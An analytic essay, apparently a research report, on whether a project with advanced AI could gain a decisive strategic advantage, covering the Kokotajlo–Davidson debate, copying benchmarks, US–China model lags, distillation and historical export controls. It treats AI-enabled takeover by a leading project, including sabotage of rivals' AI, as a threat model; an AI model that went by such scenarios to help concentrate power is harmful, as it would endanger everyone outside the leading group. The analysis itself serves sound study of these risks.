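Kokotajlo first made his case in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019). A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let its owner take over the world. He was answering people who thought AI would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster, and that no single project could get far ahead because so many would share in the progress. He agreed about the speed but thought one project could still get far enough ahead. Since the Industrial Revolution, he argued, a great power 30 years ahead of everyone else could have conquered the world. For example, the best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860. If everything happened 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of four months to three years would be enough.

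To keep such a lead, a project has to keep its secrets for that long. Kokotajlo thought this was feasible. He expected leaks and spying to become only slightly more common, because people would still be working in companies and governments much like today's. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still built its first atomic bomb four years after the United States did. Kokotajlo put the chance that a single AI project would gain a decisive strategic advantage at 30% or more.

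He later acknowledged a mistake in this argument in his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021): he had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. Suppose the leader has 100 secret ideas and its rival gains access to 100 new ideas a year, so the leader is a year ahead. If progress speeds up tenfold, the rival gains access to 100 ideas in five weeks, and the leader needs 1,000 secret ideas to stay a year ahead.

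The size of the lead therefore depends heavily on how much of its progress the leader keeps secret. In one of Kokotajlo's examples, the leading project finds 10% of its new ideas itself and gets the other 90% from public discoveries. Its rivals get the same 90%, so even if they find nothing on their own, the leader has only about 11% more ideas than they do in the long run. If the proportions were reversed, it would end up with ten times as many. The correction made him much less confident that one company could pull ahead while many others were also making progress. He still thought a decisive lead was probably more likely than in the past, because leaks and spying would not speed up as much as the technology.

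### Human engineers and a faster leader

In the comments on Davidson's 2025 essay, Kokotajlo asked readers to imagine that China's technology was advancing at 100 times the normal pace. If a Chinese company started selling a new product, he argued, American engineers would need about as long as they do now to take it apart, work out how to make it and set up production, and by then it would be hopelessly out of date.

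The engineers might be unable to copy other products at all, either because they weren't clever enough to understand the design or because they couldn't reproduce a delicate manufacturing process. Kokotajlo thought only a small fraction of the new technology would be free of all these problems.

He also expected fewer secrets to get out. If AI systems do all the research in a data centre, no human employee knows the important details, and a foreign government cannot plant a human spy among the researchers. Preventing leaks from AI systems should be easier than preventing them from a whole industry of people. The leader's better AI would also help it keep out hackers.

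Davidson agreed that spying and hacking would decline, but he guessed that they account for only a small part of diffusion. He thought most of it happens because companies sell products and publish results. His example in the Forethought essay was o1, an early OpenAI model that reasoned at length before answering. OpenAI's announcement included a graph of how performance improved with more computing, and Davidson thinks the graph alone made similar models much easier to build. Neither he nor Kokotajlo gave figures for how much technology spreads through each channel.

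Davidson mainly asked why AI would speed up invention more than copying. Someone copying a technology has clues that its inventor lacked, such as a finished product or a public description. New products would also travel between countries faster if the economy were growing 100 times as fast.

Kokotajlo then realised that he and Davidson had been imagining different situations. Kokotajlo had pictured superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than people) in one country and human engineers everywhere else, while Davidson had pictured Europeans using both American and Chinese AI. Kokotajlo agreed that diffusion might also speed up almost a hundredfold if Germany, France and Brazil each had their own superintelligent workforce, but he did not expect them to have one in time.

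Kokotajlo's argument about secrecy is also stronger for AI research than for the rest of the economy. In the 2019 post, he wrote that Britain failed to keep its industrial technology to itself because "entire economies are a lot more leaky than AI projects." To dominate world output, a country would need to use its inventions across an entire economy. It could run that economy with few human workers, but the robots and factories would be much harder to hide than research in a data centre.

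### A follower six months behind

Most of the later exchange was about a follower whose AI is six months behind. Suppose human engineers without AI would need a year to copy a product, and the leader's technology advances 100 times faster than technology does today. The table shows how out of date the copy would be.

| Speed of the follower's copying | Time to copy | Leader's progress in that time, in years at today's pace |
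|---|---|---|
| Human speed | 1 year | 100 |
| 10 times human speed | 5 weeks | 10 |
| 50 times | 1 week | 2 |
| 100 times | 4 days | 1 |

If AI makes the leader invent 100 times faster and a follower copy 100 times faster, the follower is in the same position as a copier today. Kokotajlo thought that a follower six months behind would copy much more slowly than that. In *AI 2027*, when AI is speeding up the leading project's research a hundredfold, a project six months behind does not yet have AI that matches the best human researchers. Even a follower three months behind might need a month or two to copy something, and by then the technology would be as outdated as 8- to 17-year-old technology is today.

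Davidson similarly estimated that in a software intelligence explosion as fast as the one in *AI 2027*, a six-month lead might be like having 1,000 times as many researchers, who also think four times faster and are much smarter. He conceded that German companies using Chinese AI might then be too slow to catch up. But both estimates rely on the scenario's assumptions about how fast AI would improve. If it improved more slowly, a six-month lead would matter much less.

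An outdated copy can also be worth a lot. Output now doubles every 30 years, so a country whose technology was 17 years old would produce about two-thirds as much as an otherwise identical country at the frontier. If progress were 100 times faster, a six-month lag would equal 50 years of progress at the normal speed, which is less than two doublings. The leader would then produce about three times as much as a follower of the same size, or 76% of their combined output.

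The description of Forethought's podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?* suggests that having twice a rival's output could mean being 30 years ahead in technology, enough for military dominance. But twice a rival's output is well short of 90% of output, which a six-month lead would produce only if output doubled in under two months.

### Would the followers' AI catch up before the factories were built?

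Better AI would give the leader a larger share of output only if the leader could also build more. An industrial explosion is rapid, accelerating growth in physical output, as robots and factories build more robots and factories. Davidson expects the software intelligence explosion to end first. The followers' AI would then catch up, perhaps with years of industrial growth still to come. Kokotajlo expects the two explosions to overlap, so by the time the followers' AI was nearly as good, the leader would have more than half of the world's productive capacity and could cut everyone else off.

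Davidson accepted that a leader that got this far within six months of the end of the software explosion could outgrow the world. If everyone else's stock of physical capital, such as factories and robots, stayed the same, a country that started with 20% of the world's total would have to double its stock twice to match the rest, or once every three months. A country with 5% would have to double its stock every six weeks. Davidson thought it was hard to know whether doubling times under three months would be possible so soon.

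A single company would find it even harder to overtake the rest of the world. In the Forethought essay, Davidson imagined one that started with $1 trillion of physical capital, which would have to double every month to overtake the $400 trillion owned by everyone else in nine months. In the comments, he suggested that $250 billion and a six-month lead might be more plausible. Doubling every month for six months would give that company $16 trillion, or 4% of what everyone else owned. He expected the doublings to get faster, but still thought the company would probably fail.

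Davidson thought the leader would start to fall behind if it did not overtake the rest in time. Manufacturers learn to make better machines partly by making a lot of them. Once the followers had equally good AI and more factories, they would build more machines than the leader, learn more from them and grow faster. He acknowledged that this might be wrong, because smarter AI might learn more from each machine, and a leader that had built several generations of robots one after another might have learned more than followers who built the same number all at once.

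Current estimates of doubling times favour Davidson. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder 2026) uses data on American industry to estimate that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year. According to the summary of *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, a podcast interview with Binder, he uses tables of what each industry buys from the others to work out how fast the economy could reproduce itself if labour were free. The result holds even under conservative assumptions and heavy regulation. At that pace, a six-month lead would give the leader only 59% of the combined output of two equal countries. A user who shared Moorhouse's interview with Binder on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that this kind of analysis shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little evidence of how likely it is.

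*The industrial explosion* gives two reasons to expect factories to lag behind software. AI algorithms double in efficiency every year or less, while robot technology probably takes one to four years to do the same. Robots also take longer to make more robots than AI takes to make smarter AI.

These estimates are much less reliable for technology that nobody has invented yet. Kokotajlo thought there was a 5% to 50% chance that superintelligent AI could design and build something like nanobots (microscopic robots) in under three months. Davidson agreed that the chance was above 5%. If such machines could copy themselves within weeks, a six-month lead would be enormous.

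A six-month lead would give one country most of the world's output only if several conditions held. AI would have to improve so fast that being six months behind made the followers' AI nearly useless for copying, and the followers would have to be unable to buy access to the leader's best systems. The leader's factories would also have to multiply extremely quickly, and it would need enough computing power to stay ahead. Kokotajlo described a case in which Israel had a six-month lead and 5% of the world's computing power, but then realised that the United States, with more than ten times as much, would catch up quickly. He also assumed that no other country would attack the leader or impose a very strong embargo.

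The leader might get more time by sabotaging its rivals' AI projects. Davidson considered this Kokotajlo's strongest argument. Sabotage would make the six-month figure irrelevant, because the followers' AI might not catch up for years.

### How well can AI copy software?

Some evidence on how well AI can copy software comes from *MirrorCode*, a test that the research group Epoch AI developed with METR, which evaluates AI models. An AI model gets a working program, its documentation and some example tests. It can run the program any number of times, but it cannot see the source code or use the internet. It then has to write a new program that produces exactly the same output, including on tests it has never seen. A company that has bought a rival's software and wants to make its own version is in a similar position.

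Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a program of about 16,000 lines of code for biologists, in 14 hours for $251. The copy passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests. Epoch AI believes an engineer without AI would have needed 2 to 17 weeks. Assuming a 40-hour week, the AI was 6 to 49 times faster in hours worked. In calendar time, it was 24 to 204 times faster, because it did not stop for nights and weekends.

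Opus 4.7 had the highest score when the benchmark came out, at 56%, but every model failed on the most complex programs, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*. The benchmark's developers said that the best models of a year earlier would have scored about 30% and could copy only simpler programs, such as a calendar utility (quoted in Clark 2026, *Import AI 466*). AI companies have released stronger models since, so these results understate what AI can do now.

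The AI models may have been trained on some of the original code, because the target programs are mostly open source. A follower copying a secret new product would not have this advantage. But memorisation does not seem to explain most of the results, since the models rebuilt several programs that they showed no sign of having memorised and failed to rebuild some that they had memorised. Epoch AI expects the ability to rebuild programs to carry over to unfamiliar ones, though it cannot rule out that memorisation helped.

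Copying may suit AI particularly well because a copy can be checked against the original. Many other jobs have no such check. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the organisation's standard for an employee. If they fell short partly because the tasks lacked a clear target, AI like today's might speed up copying more than invention, as Davidson's argument suggests.

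But MirrorCode does not measure how much faster AI could have invented gotree, so it cannot show whether copying or invention speeds up more. It also does not test the case that worries Kokotajlo, in which a follower six months behind tries to copy the work of an AI much smarter than its own. In MirrorCode, some of the best AI available copied programs that people had written.

### Would this work for physical products?

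Physical products are harder to copy than software. An AI can test a new version of a program in seconds and then make a million copies at almost no cost. To copy a robot, engineers have to find the right materials, build parts, test them until they break and set up a factory. They also may not be able to tell from the finished robot how it was made. Foreign buyers could take the leader's chips apart, but their country would still need the machines to make them.

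Many of these delays would affect the leader too. If a new motor needs a month of testing, the leader must wait a month before relying on the design. A follower might need fewer tests because it already knows the design works. Physical delays therefore do not necessarily favour the leader, but they make it less likely that either side would manufacture 100 times faster than people do today.

Kokotajlo and Davidson discussed one difficult case, though the copier was the AI leader. In their scenario, an American company with superintelligent AI wants to make chips without ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-printing machines. Kokotajlo thought the company could buy from ASML's suppliers and build its own machines in less than six months. Davidson thought doing without ASML would cause many months of delay, because ASML keeps its secrets on offline computers and in its employees' heads, and its factories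 contain many years' worth of its suppliers' output.

Each answer fits slightly awkwardly with the other views of the person who gave it. If AI could copy the world's most complicated machines in under six months, a follower that obtained similar AI could quickly copy the leader's machines. If copying them would take even superintelligent AI many months, followers might be slow to copy physical technology even after their AI had caught up. Neither person contradicts himself, because Kokotajlo expects followers to lack such AI and Davidson expects the industrial explosion to last for years. But both answers suggest that copying would still take time even if followers had equally good AI.

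### Countries where robots do not pay

A follower might be able to get a technology and still not use it, because human workers cost less. Coefficient Giving gives the example of a robot that does one worker's job and costs $50,000 a year to own and run. In Seattle, where the worker costs $65,000 a year, the employer would save $15,000 by using the robot. In Lilongwe, the capital of Malawi, where the worker costs $2,000, the employer would lose $48,000.

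In Latham-Proença's model, where firms automate a task once a machine becomes cheaper than a person, the delay in the poorer country is

D = h × log₂(R)

Here h is the time it takes for machine costs to halve, and R is the poorer country's ratio of machine costs to labour costs divided by the richer country's. In the robot example, R is 32.5, so Lilongwe would automate the job about five halvings after Seattle, or 15 years if costs halve every three years and five years if they halve every year.

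Wages alone exaggerate the difference. A Malawian accountant may earn a thirtieth as much as one in Seattle, but also processes fewer accounts, so the gap in cost per account is smaller. But the same machine often costs more to use in a poor country, where interest rates are higher, power cuts are more common and engineers are scarce. Latham-Proença cannot measure R directly. He based his ten-year delay mainly on the history of technologies such as the internet and mobile phones, which reached slow countries six to eight years after fast ones. He added a few years because poor countries also use new technologies less.

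When machine costs fall faster, this delay gets shorter, but automation in the frontier economy speeds up just as much. The poorer country stays the same number of cost halvings behind, so a shorter delay is not necessarily harmless.

Some delays might not shrink. Latham-Proença points out that huge profits could persuade firms to adopt machines sooner, but would do little about a lack of electricity, skills or foreign currency. Manufacturers might also sell their limited supply of robots to high-wage countries first. AI could help with some of these problems, for example by advising a Nigerian chemical plant that is short of chemical engineers. Coefficient Giving sees this as a reason for hope, but doubts that it would outweigh the other barriers.

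The income gap also depends on how much of the economy machines take over. It is fivefold in the model's central case, where machines eventually do everything. If they took over only three-quarters of the tasks that people do now, the same ten-year delay would make a country about 2.7 times poorer than it would have been without the delay. If they took over half, it would be 1.8 times poorer.

The model could also be too optimistic, because it assumes that poor countries eventually automate as fully as rich ones. Poor countries often did not adopt earlier technologies that fully. Rasmus Andersen, who commented on a draft of the Coefficient Giving post, argued that AI might remove the usual way to catch up. Countries that succeeded in the past used low wages to start exporting, then invested the profits in machines. That would not work if robots elsewhere already did the low-wage jobs.

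This doesn't apply much to the followers that Kokotajlo and Davidson discussed. Germany has high wages and already has factories, electricity and engineers, so robots would be profitable there almost as soon as in the United States. Latham-Proença treats China as part of the frontier and applies the model to other low- and middle-income countries, where 5.4 billion people live.

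## How quickly do AI advances spread between countries today?

Kokotajlo and Davidson argued mostly about a follower whose AI is six months behind the leader's. Most independent estimates from 2026 put the best Chinese models about that far back, four to eight months behind the best American models available to the public. The gap has narrowed a lot since 2023, though not steadily since early 2025. The technology for making advanced chips has spread much more slowly.

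### How far behind are the followers?

Epoch AI measures the gap with its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests of AI models. The method resembles one that examiners use. If students take different exams, an examiner can still rank them by estimating how able each student is and how hard each question is. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, does something similar. In its version, the probability that a model completes a task is

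p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

where θ is the model's ability and δ is the difficulty of the task. A model whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time. Both organisations then work out how long ago the best American models were at the follower's present level.

Two other estimates are narrower. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers only hacking skills. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the independent analyst scaling01 (2026) used Epoch AI's index to place Kimi K3, a model the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July.

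| Source | Follower | Period | Lag behind the US or closed frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese models | 2023–2025 | 7 months on average (range 4–14) |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight models | January–May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 under a stricter rule |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | 8 months |
| AISI | Best open-weight models, hacking only | Mid-2026 | 4–7 months |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 4.4–5.3 months |

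The Chinese and open-weight figures largely describe the same models. Nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight, meaning their developers publish the trained parameters for anyone to run, while the best American models are closed.

The estimates differ partly because they use different rules for deciding when a follower has caught up. For its four-month figure, Epoch AI counts an open-weight model as matching an older closed one unless the closed model is better by a statistically significant margin. If the open-weight model has to score higher, the lag is six months. Epoch AI used another rule for its seven-month Chinese average, so comparing that average with the four-month figure does not show that the gap has shrunk. The open-weight models were also 8 points behind on the index, which is about seven months of progress at the frontier's recent rate of 14 points a year.

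The choice of tests matters even more. On the tests DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro looked about as capable as American models that were two months old. On CAISI's tests, some of which are not public, it performed like GPT-5, which was eight months old. V4 Pro scored 97% on one mathematics test, where OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 100%. But on a private test of rewriting programs in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

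A likely reason is that developers train their models to do well on public tests. In October, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that ranks AI models, revised its index so that 60% of it relied on private tests or hidden answers. The gap between the best model overall and the best one from an open-weight developer grew from 3 points to 12. Some of the new tests were also harder, which may have helped widen the gap.

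Press reports often give the gap between US and Chinese models as a percentage. Caixin Global (2026) reported a figure of 2.7% from Stanford University's AI Index in April, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported about 3% in October. These are differences in test scores, which are not simple to convert into months. If both countries' models get nearly everything right on an easy test, a 3% difference could still mean a long lag.

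Kimi K3's gap with the best American models varied widely by measure. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the model beat them at building the visible parts of websites. scaling01 calculated that it was less than two months behind on the Artificial Analysis index of the time, but about five months behind on Epoch AI's. It did worse still at hacking. In UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it made 41 attempts to exploit software flaws and never gained full control of the target program, while the strongest models did so in an average of 20 attempts out of 41.

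### Is the gap closing?

*China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a report by the think tank SCSP, includes approximate figures from Epoch AI's index. Chinese models trailed US models by about 26 points in September 2023, 3 points in January 2025 and 9 points in November 2025. By the summer of 2026, Kimi K3 was 5 points behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

Other measures also showed the gap narrowing in the first half of 2026. The lag in hacking had been 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, according to AISI. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported that Bloomberg's analysts put the overall performance gap at 6% in June, down from 10–15% over the previous year.

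There is less evidence for the months since. When Artificial Analysis revised its index in October, the leading American model scored 58, which was 12 points more than Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to Artificial Analysis' *MiniMax-M4*, the Chinese model MiniMax-M4, released in December, scored 47, which is 11 points below the American score from October. But MiniMax-M4 may not be China's best model, and a single release can move these figures by several points. The evidence indicates that the gap narrowed a lot up to early 2025, with no clear trend since.

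These comparisons probably understate the American lead, because American companies have held back some of their strongest models. Anthropic's staff could use Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, but the public could not use a model of similar ability until Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June. Comparing public models could therefore miss up to three and a half months of Anthropic's lead, although the February version may have been weaker than the one Anthropic later described. Chinese companies also test models before releasing them, so only the difference between American and Chinese delays affects the gap. scaling01 guesses that more thorough safety testing in America adds about a month.

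The usual estimates also measure the age of the American models that Chinese models now match, not how long China will take to match the newest American ones. They therefore miss any large jump the leader has just made. scaling01 extended the trends on Epoch AI's index and projected that Chinese models would reach the level of Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after its announcement. Although this figure is a forecast, it is closer to the copying lag that matters for shares of output.

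### How the technology gets across

Nobody has measured how much each channel contributes. The channels are hard to separate because a company can read a rival's papers, query its models and hire its staff in the same month.

Published research is the easiest channel to study. *AI Patents in the United States and China* (Fang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tracked citations between the two countries' patents up to 2023. Chinese inventors relied heavily on recent American work, while Americans drew on Chinese patents more selectively and mostly outside the core of AI. The paper found little sign that the two countries' research was separating, despite the political tension. But patents provide little information about how companies train their best language models, and the data end before most of the recent catching up.

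A company can also help its rivals just by showing that something works. OpenAI released the first of its o1 reasoning models in September 2024. About four months later, on 20 January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1. On Epoch AI's index, R1 scored slightly higher than o1-mini, one of the September models, and slightly lower than the full o1, released in December. This fits Davidson's view that OpenAI's announcement made similar models much easier to build. However, DeepSeek may already have been working on the idea, and it could have learned from o1's answers as well as from the announcement.

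Open weights are the fastest channel, because once a developer publishes a model, anyone with enough chips can run an exact copy the same day. But little frontier American technology reaches China this way. In August 2025 OpenAI published an open-weight model that scored about 9 points lower than GPT-5, which it released two days later and kept closed. Open weights mostly spread Chinese models to other countries, including the United States.

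China's best models may no longer always be available to download. When Artificial Analysis revised its index, Moonshot had not yet published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 46. The best downloadable models scored 32, which was 26 points behind the leader. If Chinese companies start to keep their best models closed, countries without a strong AI industry could fall further behind even while China keeps up.

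The AI Futures Project, whose members include Kokotajlo, thinks that secrets about algorithms leak constantly. Companies hire away rivals' researchers with higher salaries, then ask them what they know. They can also learn a lot by reading the documents that accompany a new model or by talking to the model. The group says this is why all the big companies in both countries are within about a year of each other. Its argument is based on experience rather than measurement, and similar companies might have stayed close without any leaks.

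Theft is the hardest channel to assess, since successful thieves have good reason to hide it. Stealing algorithms would save a follower some research, while stealing a finished model's weights would remove the whole lag for that model. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, China tries both but never quite closes the gap because it has fewer chips.

### Distillation

Distillation means training one AI model on the outputs of a stronger one. The stronger model answers questions or shows how to do a task. Developers keep the useful answers and train their own model to produce similar ones. They do not need the stronger model's weights or code.

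Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, corporate disclosures and government documents, and found that distillation had grown from academic experiments into a mainstream industrial practice (AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, 2026). In one example, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and translated them with a smaller OpenAI model. They used the resulting 10,750 examples, in two languages, to train Qwen2.5-72B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. They described this work in November 2024, two months after OpenAI released the first o1 models.

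A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation appeals to companies short of computing power because they can pay for an expensive answer once and reuse it many times. But a distilled model does not gain all the abilities of the original, and training it still takes chips. The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that relying too much on distillation could leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

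Anthropic has accused four Chinese companies of collecting at least 44.8 million exchanges with its Claude models, according to SCSP, and has linked about 49,000 fraudulent accounts to such distillation campaigns. It attributed 28.8 million exchanges over about six weeks, or some 640,000 a day, to operators affiliated with Alibaba. It also said MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within a day of the model's release. Nobody has independently verified Anthropic's counts. Distillation is also legal and common elsewhere, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to train competitors.

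A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed, saying it was one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

The timing gives some support to the second view. Chinese models had closed most of the gap by January 2025, when R1 came out, but the campaign that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba's affiliates took place in the spring of 2026. DeepSeek, which made R1, accounts for only about 150,000 of the alleged exchanges, or 0.3%. This evidence is far from decisive, because DeepSeek could have used other companies' models, earlier campaigns may have gone unnoticed, and the Shanghai researchers needed only 5,000 answers.

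Kimi K3's poor results in hacking may point the other way. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, has accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models, and The Decoder reads the hacking results as support for the accusation. Distillation could produce such an uneven model if the answers it was trained on covered programming well but included little about hacking, though Moonshot might just have put more effort into programming. Chinese models have improved faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis index since autumn 2025, but scaling01 lists several possible causes besides distillation. One is that catching up may be easier when someone else has shown which direction to take.

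The answer affects how much a leader could gain from blocking diffusion. If the official is right, Chinese companies resemble the main follower in Gan's model, which gets about four-fifths of its initial progress from the leader and would slow down a lot without that help. If the people close to the developers are right, the companies are more like Gan's other follower, which keeps pace through its own research. A crackdown on distillation would partly test which view is right, though tighter chip controls at the same time would make the result harder to interpret. In November, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* that the two measures together could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind.

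### Chips have spread more slowly

The United States has about 74% of the world's high-end AI computing capacity and China has 14%, according to a Federal Reserve analysis cited by Just Security. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the American think tank CNAS, describes China's deficit in computing power as large and growing. China's AI models are months behind those of the United States, even though it has only about a fifth as much computing power.

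A researcher can learn about a new algorithm by reading a paper or using a model, but making the most advanced chips requires many years of manufacturing experience and machines that only ASML has managed to build. The AI Futures Project expects that China could make significant numbers of its own advanced chips in the early 2030s, or in the late 2030s if the United States strictly enforces its export controls. One of Huawei's recent AI systems needed about twice as much chip material and memory as Nvidia's best to do the same work, and it still relied on Taiwanese and South Korean parts.

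Export controls cause some of this delay, so it does not show how quickly chipmaking would spread if governments left it alone. Chips are also easier to get than the ability to make them, and Chinese companies have bought smuggled chips and rented computing power abroad. Chris McGuire said in a Council on Foreign Relations discussion that, according to the White House, Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on banned American chips in Thailand.

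The United States does not lead in every physical technology either. The Stanford report puts China ahead in robots, as Caixin Global noted, and robots would matter a great deal in an industrial explosion.

### What a lag of months would mean after AGI

Suppose the lag in AI models applied to two otherwise equal economies. If output doubled every year, the leader would produce 56% of their combined output with a four-month lag and 61% with an eight-month lag. If output doubled every two months, those shares would be 80% and 94%. The disagreement between today's estimates of the lag therefore matters little unless growth becomes extremely fast.

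There is some evidence that lags can shrink as progress speeds up. On Epoch AI's index, GPT-4 scored about 126 in March 2023, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, among the best models of its time, scored 130 in June 2024. Since then, the best models' scores have risen about four times as fast, while China's lag has fallen from 14 months in May 2024 to between four and eight months. Followers would need to repeat this on a much larger scale to hold their share after AGI. But this evidence comes from a single case, and Chinese companies were new to the field in 2023 and had plenty of easy progress to make.

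Today's lag also depends on access that a leader might withdraw. American companies sell their models to the public and announce what those models can do, and their researchers change jobs. A company with AGI could keep its best system to itself and use it to run its own laboratories and factories. Rivals would then have no outputs to distil and might not know what the system could do. If AI did most of the research, they would also have fewer researchers to hire.

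Access to the model might not be enough either. The AI Futures Project estimates that having 1,000 times as many top AI researchers would speed up progress only 25-fold, because they would have to share the same chips for their experiments. Even if China obtained an American AGI on the day it was finished, China's current share of computing power would let it run only about a fifth as many copies as the United States could.

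## What did past attempts to block the spread of technology cost and achieve?

During the Industrial Revolution, Britain tried to stop its textile machines and the people who could build them from leaving the country. In the 1940s the United States tried to keep the atomic bomb to itself. Both attempts eventually failed, as did much of the Western effort to keep computers from the Soviet bloc. The current attempt to keep China from getting the most advanced chipmaking machines has been more successful so far.

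| Technology | Leader's first use | Follower's first equivalent | Copying lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water-powered cotton spinning | Britain, 1771 | United States, 1790 | 19 years |
| Atomic bomb | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 | 4 years |
| IBM System/360 computers | United States, 1965 | Soviet bloc, about 1972 | About 7 years |
| Extreme-ultraviolet chipmaking | ASML's customers, 2019 | None in China by late 2026 | More than 7 years |

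Copying would have taken some time even if nobody had tried to stop it, so these lags overstate the delay that blocking caused. That delay is the actual lag minus the time copying would have taken anyway, and nobody can observe that time.

### Britain's textile machinery

A British law of 1719 banned skilled craftsmen from taking their trades abroad, and Parliament later banned exports of textile machinery. It had reason to worry about France. According to ERIH's *On Early Technology Transfer*, the French government spent several decades using John Holker, an exile born near Manchester, to obtain English tools and samples and to lure experienced workers to France.

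The British state was too weak to enforce these laws. Smugglers loaded heavy machinery at major ports and could even insure it, according to the blog post *Export Controls During the Industrial Revolution*. *Damming the Flood* (Jeremy, 1977) uses government records to show that the policy also became more contradictory. Parliament let craftsmen emigrate freely from 1824 but kept controls on machinery exports until 1843, so in the years between, a mechanic could legally leave with the knowledge to build a machine that he could not legally export.

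Skilled workers mattered more than machines. In 1789 Samuel Slater, who had just finished an apprenticeship in an English cotton mill, sailed to America posing as a farm labourer. His backers in Rhode Island already owned spinning machines but could not get them to work properly. By the end of 1790, Slater had water-powered machines running. Grace's Guide's *Expatriate British Engineers in the Industrial Revolution* reports that buyers of British machines and designs in many countries often made little progress until they also hired British engineers.

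British machine makers lost foreign customers because of the policy. Many industrialists opposed it for this reason, and because they expected it to push other countries to develop their own machines.

The bans probably didn't delay America by much. The 19-year lag was shorter than the 25 years that Comin and Hobijn estimate the United States took to adopt the steamship. America also spent eight of the 19 years fighting a war of independence.

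### The atomic bomb

The Soviet Union started its first nuclear reactor four years after the United States did. It tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, also four years behind, so the gap stayed about the same.

The physicist Klaus Fuchs and other spies inside the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme, gave Moscow detailed information about the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb followed the American design closely. Historians often estimate that this saved the Soviet Union a year or two, so its lag behind the United States might otherwise have been five or six years.

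The United States also made a lot public. The bombing of Hiroshima proved that a bomb would work, much as OpenAI's announcement of o1 showed rivals that reasoning models were worth building. A few days after the bombing, the American government published a long report on the project. It left out the details of the bomb's design but described the main ways of producing the material for it.

Uranium was harder to get than information. The American and British governments tried to buy as much of the world's supply as they could, and the Soviet Union was short of uranium until it seized stocks in Germany and expanded mining in Eastern Europe. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, had expected the Soviet Union to need up to 20 years to build a bomb. He overestimated how scarce uranium was and underestimated how much Soviet industry could do when the government gave the bomb project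 absolute priority.

Secrecy also strained American relations with Britain. In 1946 Congress passed a law that cut off nuclear cooperation even with Britain, whose scientists had helped build the bomb. Britain did not test its own until 1952, three years after the Soviet Union. British scientists knew a great deal about the American bomb, but their government did not decide to build one until 1947 and had less money to spend. So access to knowledge was not the only factor in how long Britain took, and may not have been the main one.

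### CoCom

From 1949 to 1994, the United States and its allies coordinated their export controls on the Soviet bloc through a committee called CoCom. Its lists covered arms, nuclear equipment and civilian goods with military uses, including computers and precision machine tools. CoCom was not based on a treaty. Each government enforced the lists itself, and all members had to agree to any exception.

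In the late 1960s the Soviet government decided to copy IBM's System/360 computers. The first copies appeared around 1972, when IBM was already selling the next generation. Soviet engineers could obtain Western machines and manuals, but they struggled to manufacture enough reliable components. Documents that a KGB officer passed to French intelligence in the early 1980s revealed a large, organised Soviet programme for acquiring Western technology.

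Companies sometimes broke export rules for fairly small profits. In the early 1980s the Japanese company Toshiba Machine sold the Soviet Union advanced milling machines for making submarine propellers, and described them as simpler ones on its export application. The Norwegian company Kongsberg supplied the computer controls. American officials said the machines made Soviet submarines much quieter, although the submarines had started getting quieter before the machines arrived.

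The allies also disagreed about how much trade to give up. In 1982 the United States tried to stop European companies from supplying equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. The British, French, West German and Italian governments backed their companies, and the United States lifted its sanctions within months.

The costs drew complaints but were small relative to the American economy. A National Academy of Sciences panel estimated that national security export controls cost American companies about $9.3 billion in lost sales in 1985, or roughly 0.2% of national output. Much of the lost business was with friendly countries, whose companies bought elsewhere to avoid the paperwork.

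CoCom probably widened the Soviet lag in computing, but it is hard to tell by how much. Soviet factories had little incentive to adopt new technology, and they often made poor use of the Western equipment they did get.

### China and extreme-ultraviolet lithography

Lithography machines use light to print circuits on silicon. The most advanced use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML makes them commercially. The United States began pressing the Dutch government in 2018 to stop ASML from selling EUV machines to China, and ASML says it has never sold one there, as Reuters reported in *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025). Later controls also covered many of the older machines, which use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light.

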